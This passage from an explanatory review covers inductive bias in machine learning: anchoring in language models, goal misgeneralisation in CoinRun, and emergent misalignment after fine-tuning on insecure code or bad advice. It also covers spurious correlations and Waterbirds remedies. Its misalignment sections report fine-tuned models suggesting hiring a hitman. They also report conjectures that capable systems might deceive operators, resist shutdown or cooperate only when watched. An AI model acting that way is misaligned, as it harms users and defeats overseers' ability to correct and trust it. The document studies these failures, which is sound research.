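There is also little evidence that v represents a bias. Random directions reduced the biases too, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. The changes may simply have made the networks less responsive to details of the prompt, whether relevant or not. For Llama, average performance on 25 other tests fell by less than one percentage point, but for Qwen, correcting judgment biases lowered it by 19 points.

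### Harmful priors or useful habits

All these tests rest on the assumption that the added feature should not affect the answer, but in ordinary text it often carries information. Someone who asks whether a manager will spend more than 87 percent of a budget probably considers that figure plausible. The choice between equivalent wordings can also be informative. A doctor who mentions the mortality rate instead of the survival rate may be advising caution. Gigerenzer and Brighton defended human heuristics in a similar way.

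Bayes' rule shows how far a number ought to move an estimate. Suppose a model's own best guess for the marketing budget is 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose also that the numbers people mention in such questions scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of 40 points. If both errors are bell-shaped and independent, the mentioned number should receive a weight of

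$$\frac{20^2}{20^2 + 40^2} = 0.2.$$

An anchor of 87 percent should then raise the estimate by 0.2 × 47 = 9.4 points, or about 0.09 on Kraishan's scale. A test would count this as bias, although it is the best use of the information. If the model's own guess had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the weight would be about 0.015 and the estimate would barely move. If the number came from a roulette wheel, the weight should be zero.

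Some early tests used anchors that a sensible reader would consider. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) found that answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently followed high and low hints. According to Huang, Bie and colleagues, the hints included facts and expert opinions. Moving towards an expert's estimate is an error only if the model moves too far.

Huang, Bie and colleagues compared two kinds of anchor. For example, they asked whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500 before asking for the number, and they mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on 114 before asking for the weight of a pelican. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 36.7 percent of questions of the first kind and 12.8 percent of the second. One would expect this difference if the model habitually gives less weight to irrelevant numbers. But the two tests used different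 questions and different thresholds for counting an effect, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found contrary evidence. He gave six small open models a number, described as the result of a roulette wheel or spinner, and asked what percentage of United Nations countries belong to some group. Raising the number from 10 to 65 typically raised the models' estimates by about 7 points, compared with 20 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment with people. A reader who believed the number was random would have had no reason to change their estimate. However, each prompt also asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller than the number, which could make the number seem relevant. The models were also old and weak, and may partly have repeated a number they had just processed.

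A better test would use the same questions and numbers and change only the stated source, from an expert to a passer-by to a roulette wheel. It would also measure how much a model knows about each question from how widely its answers vary without an anchor. If anchoring is a useful habit, the shift should shrink as the source becomes less reliable or the model's knowledge improves, and disappear when the source is a roulette wheel. A shift that stays the same across these conditions would suggest a harmful prior. Takenami and colleagues' negotiations come closest to this test because they varied what the buyer knew about the opening price. When buyers knew the price was inflated, o1 and Qwen2.5 lost about half as much as before and QwQ lost nothing, while GPT-4o barely improved.

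Researchers could also collect real questions in which people mention a number and check whether a model's estimates are closer to the truth with the number or without it. If they are closer with it, a correction that makes the model ignore all such numbers would make its estimates less accurate. Tests of a correction should therefore include prompts with a relevant number, such as an expert's estimate, to confirm that the number still influences the answer.

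## When training data fit more than one goal

Anchoring shifts single answers, but an inductive bias can have a much wider effect when it determines which goal a system pursues or which general trait a language model acquires. Training rewards behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in every training situation, just as two rules fitted the spam filter's training messages in the first section.

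### A coin at the end of every level

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents perform on new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles, some of which move. Its only reward comes from a coin at the far right.

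In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities after a distribution shift but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. An agent that got stuck would instead show a capability failure.

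Counting collected coins understates the problem, because a coin often lies in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, and the difference could arise because the first agent avoided obstacles better.

The agents might also have learned to run to the wall rather than to the right, because the coin lay next to a wall in training. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent continued through it in all 114 trials. The training method also uses a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. It had learned to treat the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the component that chooses actions had learned from the same data to move right.

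In another game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape, so the choice came from the agent's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal if it depends on simpler features than the real goal, much as shortcuts do, or if the agent reaches it more often.

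A few levels where the goals conflict can be enough to correct the preference. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in new levels. Other preferences persisted longer. When the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

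Calling any of this a "goal" needs some justification, since the agent might only be repeating memorised movements. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ through a level, and count the agent as goal-directed if

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the average probability of the path for agents that pursue various goals, and the right side is its average probability for programs that follow fixed rules without a goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7 percent for a program that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal rests on its behaviour alone.

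### Harmful answers from insecure code

Fine-tuning can similarly fail to settle how a language model behaves in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new tests. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about a husband, for instance, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers, who first reported this in February 2025, call it *emergent misalignment*.

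They asked eight open questions many times and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50 percent. These figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

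Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. In the third and most informative control, the user openly asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a security class. Those models did not become similarly misaligned either, so the code alone cannot explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Code with a hidden flaw fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user".

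The effect does not require code or earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning a model on number sequences from another model instructed to be evil, after deleting that instruction from the data. They also found it in a pretrained model that had received no other fine-tuning. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers are scattered across subjects and serve no particular goal. Both still start from training data that fit a narrow rule as well as a broad one.

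### Why the broad solution wins

If the data fit both the narrow rule and the broad one, something else must favour the broad one. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated this in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. They then tried to train a model that would misbehave only on medical questions.

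Adding good advice on other subjects did not work. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share was low enough to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either. The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty:

$$\text{total} = \text{error on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{change in the model's answers on other subjects}.$$

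The measure of change was how far the model's word probabilities moved from those of the original model (the KL divergence). The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to general questions. A model can therefore learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, but ordinary training does not produce this narrow solution.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways. First, they multiplied the weight changes from fine-tuning by different factors and measured the training error at each overall size. The broad solution reached a lower error than the narrow one, and typically needed a smaller change to do so. Second, they disturbed the weight changes x with random changes y at right angles to x:

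$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y.$$

If x and y have the same length, x′ does too, so the test changes only the direction. The narrow solution's error rose faster at every ε. Third, a narrow model became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty.

A toy model shows how a preference for small weight changes can spread a trait. Suppose fine-tuning can change a general tendency to do harm by *a* and a tendency to do harm only in medicine by *b*. The push towards a harmful answer is *sa* + *b* on medical questions and *sa* on all others, where *s* measures how strongly the pretrained network responds to the general change. Fitting the training data requires a push of 5 on medical questions.

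| Solution | a | b | Size of change, √(a² + b²) | Push on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Smallest change if s = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Smallest change if s = 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Gradient descent on squared error, starting from no change, ends at the smallest change that fits the data, as in the two-weight example in the third section. The misbehaviour therefore spreads, and spreads further if pretraining has left the network with a strong general response. The penalty on other subjects forces *a* to zero. Soligo, Turner and colleagues do not explain why pretraining makes misalignment so efficient to represent.

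The toy model also cannot explain why the broad solution had a lower training error, since all three of its solutions fit the data equally well. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to detect medical questions and incurs a large loss on each one it misses. For example, a broad model that always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5 has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. A narrow model that gives it a probability of 0.7 nine times out of ten but 0.01 the tenth time has a higher average cross-entropy, 0.78, even though its average probability is also higher. A reader objected that language models are very good at detecting medical questions, so they should rarely miss one. The researchers had not yet tested the suggestion.

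Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better general behaviour at the same or a lower training error. This supports the claim that the broad solution is the default, though varying the learning rate tests only a few of the possible ways to train.

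### Rival explanations

One popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on harmful answers selects a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a network's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4 percent. Removing them from the weight updates had almost no effect. These results fit Soligo and Turner's account well, because a character that the network can already imitate would be an easy way to fit the data.

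Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close a network's internal activity for each of 822 user prompts was to its average activity for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to receive more harmful answers, with a rank correlation between distance and harm that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

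Li and colleagues also tested whether different datasets produce misalignment along the same internal direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3 percent. This is good evidence against a single direction for every dataset. The correlation with distance is less decisive. Li and colleagues reported it for the best-performing layer, which makes it look stronger. A broad tendency could also weaken with distance, and the toy model would behave that way if questions resembling medical ones triggered part of the medical tendency.

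Weight changes cannot fully explain emergent misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that harmful examples in a prompt can produce it without any training. A model's existing representations would have to account for those cases.

Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and compared the two versions of each. Only two models became more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. But Betley and colleagues cite work that found emergent misalignment in much smaller models trained on harmful advice, so the size needed probably depends on the data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's affected models, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. Five of seven affected runs had an earlier point where the model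 had learned at least 90 percent of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own training curves that stopping early would not let a model learn the task without becoming misaligned.

Details of the data can mislead too. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and at first found that 40 good examples reversed most of it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the team matched the lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalisation as still contested, and cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

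### Good conduct that spreads

The tendency to learn a broad trait from narrow data also makes much ordinary fine-tuning useful. Instruction data cannot contain every request users will make, but a model trained on them usually follows instructions for tasks the data do not include. If models learned only the narrowest rule that fits the data, developers would need examples of every task.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, measured how far safe behaviour spreads. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful, and more than 90 percent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe responses to one kind of request, about either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had written the safe responses by criticising and revising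 unsafe ones according to one of four sets of ethical principles.

All eight narrowly trained models became much safer on a general test of harmful requests. Even the worst had a rate of harmful answers about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's. The researchers had removed any harassment examples that involved weapons and any examples of illegal acts that involved misinformation. The models improved on these excluded subjects too, so they had learned more than how to handle the requests they were trained on. Models trained on a broad range of harmful requests were safer still.

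A model that refused every request would score perfectly on a test of harmful ones, so the safety scores alone do not show that the models acquired good values. Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements of ethical belief. Models trained on responses based on consequentialist principles, which judge acts by their results, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with ones about strict duties. Training on duty-based principles had the opposite effect. The pattern was weaker for the fourth set of principles, which told the model to defer to humans. Most of the models had learned something more specific than refusal, though their agreement with a statement does not show that they would act on it.

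A model that learned good conduct earlier can still lose it through later narrow training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI systems behaved better at first, but still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice.

### Conjectures about more capable systems

Langosco and colleagues connect their game results to a concern about highly capable systems. Complex tasks offer many substitutes for the intended goal, so it may be hard to predict which one such a system will learn. The system could use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal, and might seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down because doing so would help it achieve that goal. As an analogy, the researchers note that evolution selected people for reproduction, but people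 tend to care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

No experiment described here tests that conjecture. The CoinRun agents had no operators to deceive, and their "goal" was to move in one direction on a screen. Langosco and colleagues say they have not demonstrated *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Emergent misalignment involves much more capable models, but the harmful answers do not seem to serve a goal, so they are weak evidence about hidden ones. Betley and colleagues also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

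A central uncertainty is whether more varied training would remove the ambiguity. For the CoinRun agents, moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough. But some situations where two goals lead to different behaviour may be hard to reproduce in training. For example, while its operators are watching, a system that cooperates because it shares their aims would earn the same reward as one that cooperates because it is being watched.

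## Detecting and correcting a harmful bias

The CoinRun agents seemed to be collecting coins until researchers moved the coin. A harmful bias in a classifier is just as easy to miss when the spurious feature nearly always matches the label. If they match in 95 percent of cases, a model that uses only the spurious feature scores 95 percent overall but 0 percent on the cases where they differ.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset with this problem, *Waterbirds*, which is now a standard test. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

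| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95 percent. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3 percent, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0 percent. The model had fitted the few exceptions to the background rule in the training data without learning to classify new ones reliably.

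*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy of a model f in the group g where it does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Calculating worst-group accuracy requires a group label for every test image and enough images in each group. Sagawa and colleagues could create extra test images of the rare combinations of bird and background, but most developers have to split the data they have. A random sample of 1,200 images with the same imbalance as the training set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single error would change that group's score by about 7 percentage points.

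### Tests that expose the bias

If developers can separate the features, they can shuffle one of them across the test cases, as Shah and colleagues did. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and the background matches the bird in 95 percent of images. Shuffling the backgrounds leaves a match in half the images, so the accuracy of a model that uses only the background falls from 95 to 50 percent, while the accuracy of a model that uses only the bird stays the same.

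Another test changes one feature of a single case while the correct label stays the same, for example by moving a duck from a lake to a forest. If the prediction changes, it is either an error or a lucky correction. But the alteration itself can affect the prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of blacking out a handwritten 0 or 1 to test whether a network can classify an image without it. The network may treat the black area as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

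Both tests work only for features that someone already suspects. Testing on data from a new hospital or camera can reveal a problem nobody expected, but a lower score does not show what caused it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two models with the same training data, design and test score often differ in how well they do at a new site. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but may behave differently elsewhere.

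One of their illustrations is a standard model of epidemics. Early on, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.4 and D = 5 the rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.3 and D = 10 it is also 0.2. Early case counts cannot distinguish these two settings. Yet at the peak of the epidemic, the model predicts that 15 percent of the population will be infected at once in the first setting and 30 percent in the second.

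D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on pixelated images, but its copies still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

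The researchers found similar variation in medical models. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if only the seed has changed.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group is doing worst, a method known as *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO:

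$$\min_w \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[\ell(w; x, y)\big].$$

Here w stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss on one example. The algorithm also keeps a weight q for each group, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, pick a training example from it, and calculate the loss.
2. Multiply that group's q by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the group weights so that they sum to 1.
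3. Adjust the network by gradient descent on that example, with the step multiplied by the group's q.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each and η is 0.1. If one group has a loss of 2 and the others have none, its weight rises to 0.71 after ten updates.

This does little for a network that can memorise all its training data, because every group's loss then approaches zero and no group has a much higher loss than the others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with weight decay 10,000 times stronger than usual or by stopping after a single pass through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

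| Training | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every image | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The restriction thus had opposite effects under the two training objectives. A network that cannot fit every image fails first on the exceptions when training minimises the average loss. When training minimises the worst group's loss, the network has to learn the exceptions too, and the restriction helps what it learns about them carry over to new images.

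Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues compensated for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

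### Rebalancing the data

A simpler remedy is to make the groups count equally in training. A developer can give each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, or keep only 56 images from each group, which discards 95 percent of the data. Either way, the background matches the bird only half the time, so it no longer predicts the label.

In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4 percent for group DRO. Reweighting did not help on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the fifth section, where words such as "never" are spuriously associated with contradiction. Its worst-group accuracy there was 64.8 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for ordinary training and 77.7 percent for group DRO.

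Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing the data matched the best specialised methods of the time. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether networks trained on Waterbirds had failed to learn about birds, or had learned about them and relied on the background anyway. When they tested the networks on birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. For a network whose training data contained no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, it rose from 38.4 to 94.0 percent. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored only slightly higher, at 95.5 percent.

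The networks had therefore extracted the necessary information, and the problem was mainly how the last layer used it. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, described in the fifth section. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, had probably helped, although Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on some other datasets without pretraining.

Their remedy, *deep feature reweighting*, works as follows:

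1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on those images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

They repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. The table shows their comparison on Waterbirds. The scores are no longer current, and the figure for ordinary training is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' because the training details differed. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

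| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | validation images | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Equal-sized groups | training and validation images | 89.1% | not given |
| Group DRO | training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| New last layer | validation images | 92.9% | 94.2% |

A new last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers extract. Training a new last layer worked less well when every training image contained a simple digit that matched its label and the robust feature was the difference between a car and a truck.

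Later work suggested that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training data, which would mean developers don't need group labels. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether the implicit bias of gradient descent could explain this, but their experiments did not support that explanation. Retraining helped only when the held-out images had better group balance than the training data, and gave no improvement when the balance was the same.

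Some methods improve the balance without group labels. One weights each held-out image in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the right label. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. This works if the network's errors are mostly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but wrongly labelled images would gain weight too.

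### Training models that must differ

If nobody knows which feature is spurious, a developer can train several models that use different features and choose between them later. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, did this by training models together to minimise

$$\sum_i \text{error}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \text{average of } \nabla f_i(x)\cdot\nabla f_j(x).$$

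The gradient ∇f lists how much a model's output would change if each input number increased slightly. If two models respond only to the background, their gradients point the same way and the penalty is high. If one responds only to the background and the other only to the bird, the dot product of their gradients is zero.

They tested the method on images made of four blocks, each of which predicted the label. To see whether a model used a particular block, they randomised the other three and measured the model's accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy among 32 models for each block; chance is 50 percent. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of network when only that block predicted the label in training.

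| Block | Different seeds only | With the penalty | Block trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

All the models used the handwritten digit when trained without the penalty. After the penalty was added, each of the other blocks was learned by some of the models, although the most complex blocks remained hard to learn.

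The gains were smaller on real photographs. In a test of recognising activities, such as climbing, in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 models improved from 64.9 to 67.1 percent. Teney and colleagues picked that model by its test score, so these figures show what a perfect choice would achieve. A developer would have to choose using other evidence, such as a few images from a new place.

### Why one environment is not enough

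If the bird and the background match in every training image, the data cannot show whether the labels depend on the bird or the background, just as the pictures of stars and moons could not separate shape from location. These two possibilities give opposite answers for a waterbird on land. A model that is 90 percent accurate on mismatched images if the labels depend on the bird would be 10 percent accurate if they depend on the background, so no architecture or penalty can do better than 50 percent in both cases.

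The problem remains if both features are imperfect but equally predictive. Imagine two nature reserves that supply the same number of images.

| Feature | Right in reserve A | Right in reserve B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 98% | 82% | 90% |

If the two features err independently within each reserve, they are statistically interchangeable in the pooled data, and no analysis of those data can identify the better one. Marking each image with its reserve reveals that only the shape is equally reliable in both. Methods for *invariant learning* use this kind of information to favour features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments.

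Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that learning invariant features from pooled data requires a further inductive bias or additional information. Even two environments may be too few, since a feature that is stable in both could fail in a third.

Every remedy described here therefore depends on information from outside the ordinary training examples. Group DRO and balancing use group labels, and someone must decide which feature is suspect before supplying them. Just Train Twice replaces the labels with the assumption that difficult examples are the exceptions, but its developers still used group labels to choose its settings. The learned activation functions in the sixth section needed validation images in which only the desired feature predicted the label.

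The group labels do not have to be perfect. In an experiment on classifying hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature, gender, with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training. But each added yes/no feature doubles the number of groups, so five features and two labels make 64. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the groups soon become too small to represent the cases they are meant to cover.

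### Recent comparisons

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared remedies under conditions closer to medical practice, with few images and validation data as skewed as the training data. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes small changes to an image until the network's answer changes, then adds the altered images to the training data to break the spurious correlation. A person or another model still has to judge whether a change affects the true label.

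Bender had helped develop the top-ranked method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The study also applied group DRO to networks that were already biased, whereas developers usually apply it from the start of training. The study's practical findings depend less on how the methods ranked. An automated tool for finding groups worked poorly when features were complex or groups were very small, and choosing between models was unreliable because the validation data contained too few exceptions.

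In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise developers to consult the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

Models pretrained on very large and varied datasets still rely on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images, using 124 kinds of spurious correlation found in real datasets. The best model answered 37.1 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers built the test from GPT-4o's errors, so the score does not show how often such errors occur in normal use. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, and the researchers suggest that the improvement extends to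 kinds of correlation absent from the training examples.

Some methods for correcting pretrained models need no training examples. *$A^2$* (2026) presents one in which a language model reads a description of the task and suggests which features are spurious and which are helpful. The method then weakens the spurious features inside the network and strengthens the helpful ones. The quality of the language model's suggestions limits how well the correction works.

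*BiasFlow* (2026) notes that a network can have a high worst-group score and still represent the spurious feature. After last-layer retraining, for instance, the earlier layers still detect the background. If a developer later trains another last layer on unbalanced data, the network could start relying on the background again.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Kirichenko and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 percentage points but lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. On MNLI, average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

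A corrected model can be expected to lose some accuracy when the spurious feature helps with difficult cases. Suppose a blurred bird photographed on water looks three times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird. If backgrounds match the bird 95 percent of the time, the water favours a waterbird by 19 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 3, so "waterbird" is right 86 percent of the time. A corrected model ignores the background and answers "landbird", which is usually wrong as long as the old correlation holds, but right 75 percent of the time where backgrounds carry no information.

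Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how common the exceptions are in use. Take a model that scores 99 percent on typical cases and 75 percent on exceptions, and a corrected one that scores 94 percent on both. If a share p of cases are exceptions, the averages are equal when

$$99(1-p) + 75p = 94,$$

or p ≈ 0.21. Below that share, the original model makes fewer errors overall, although a developer may still prefer the corrected one if errors on exceptions are more harmful.

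D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases where correcting a bias must lower ordinary accuracy from cases where it need not. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and these marks may reflect information that the photograph does not contain. If they do, a network that ignores the marks must lose some accuracy on such photographs. But if the robust feature determines the label almost completely, as a clearly visible bird does, a model that uses only that feature can score as well as one that uses the background, provided that training can find such a model.
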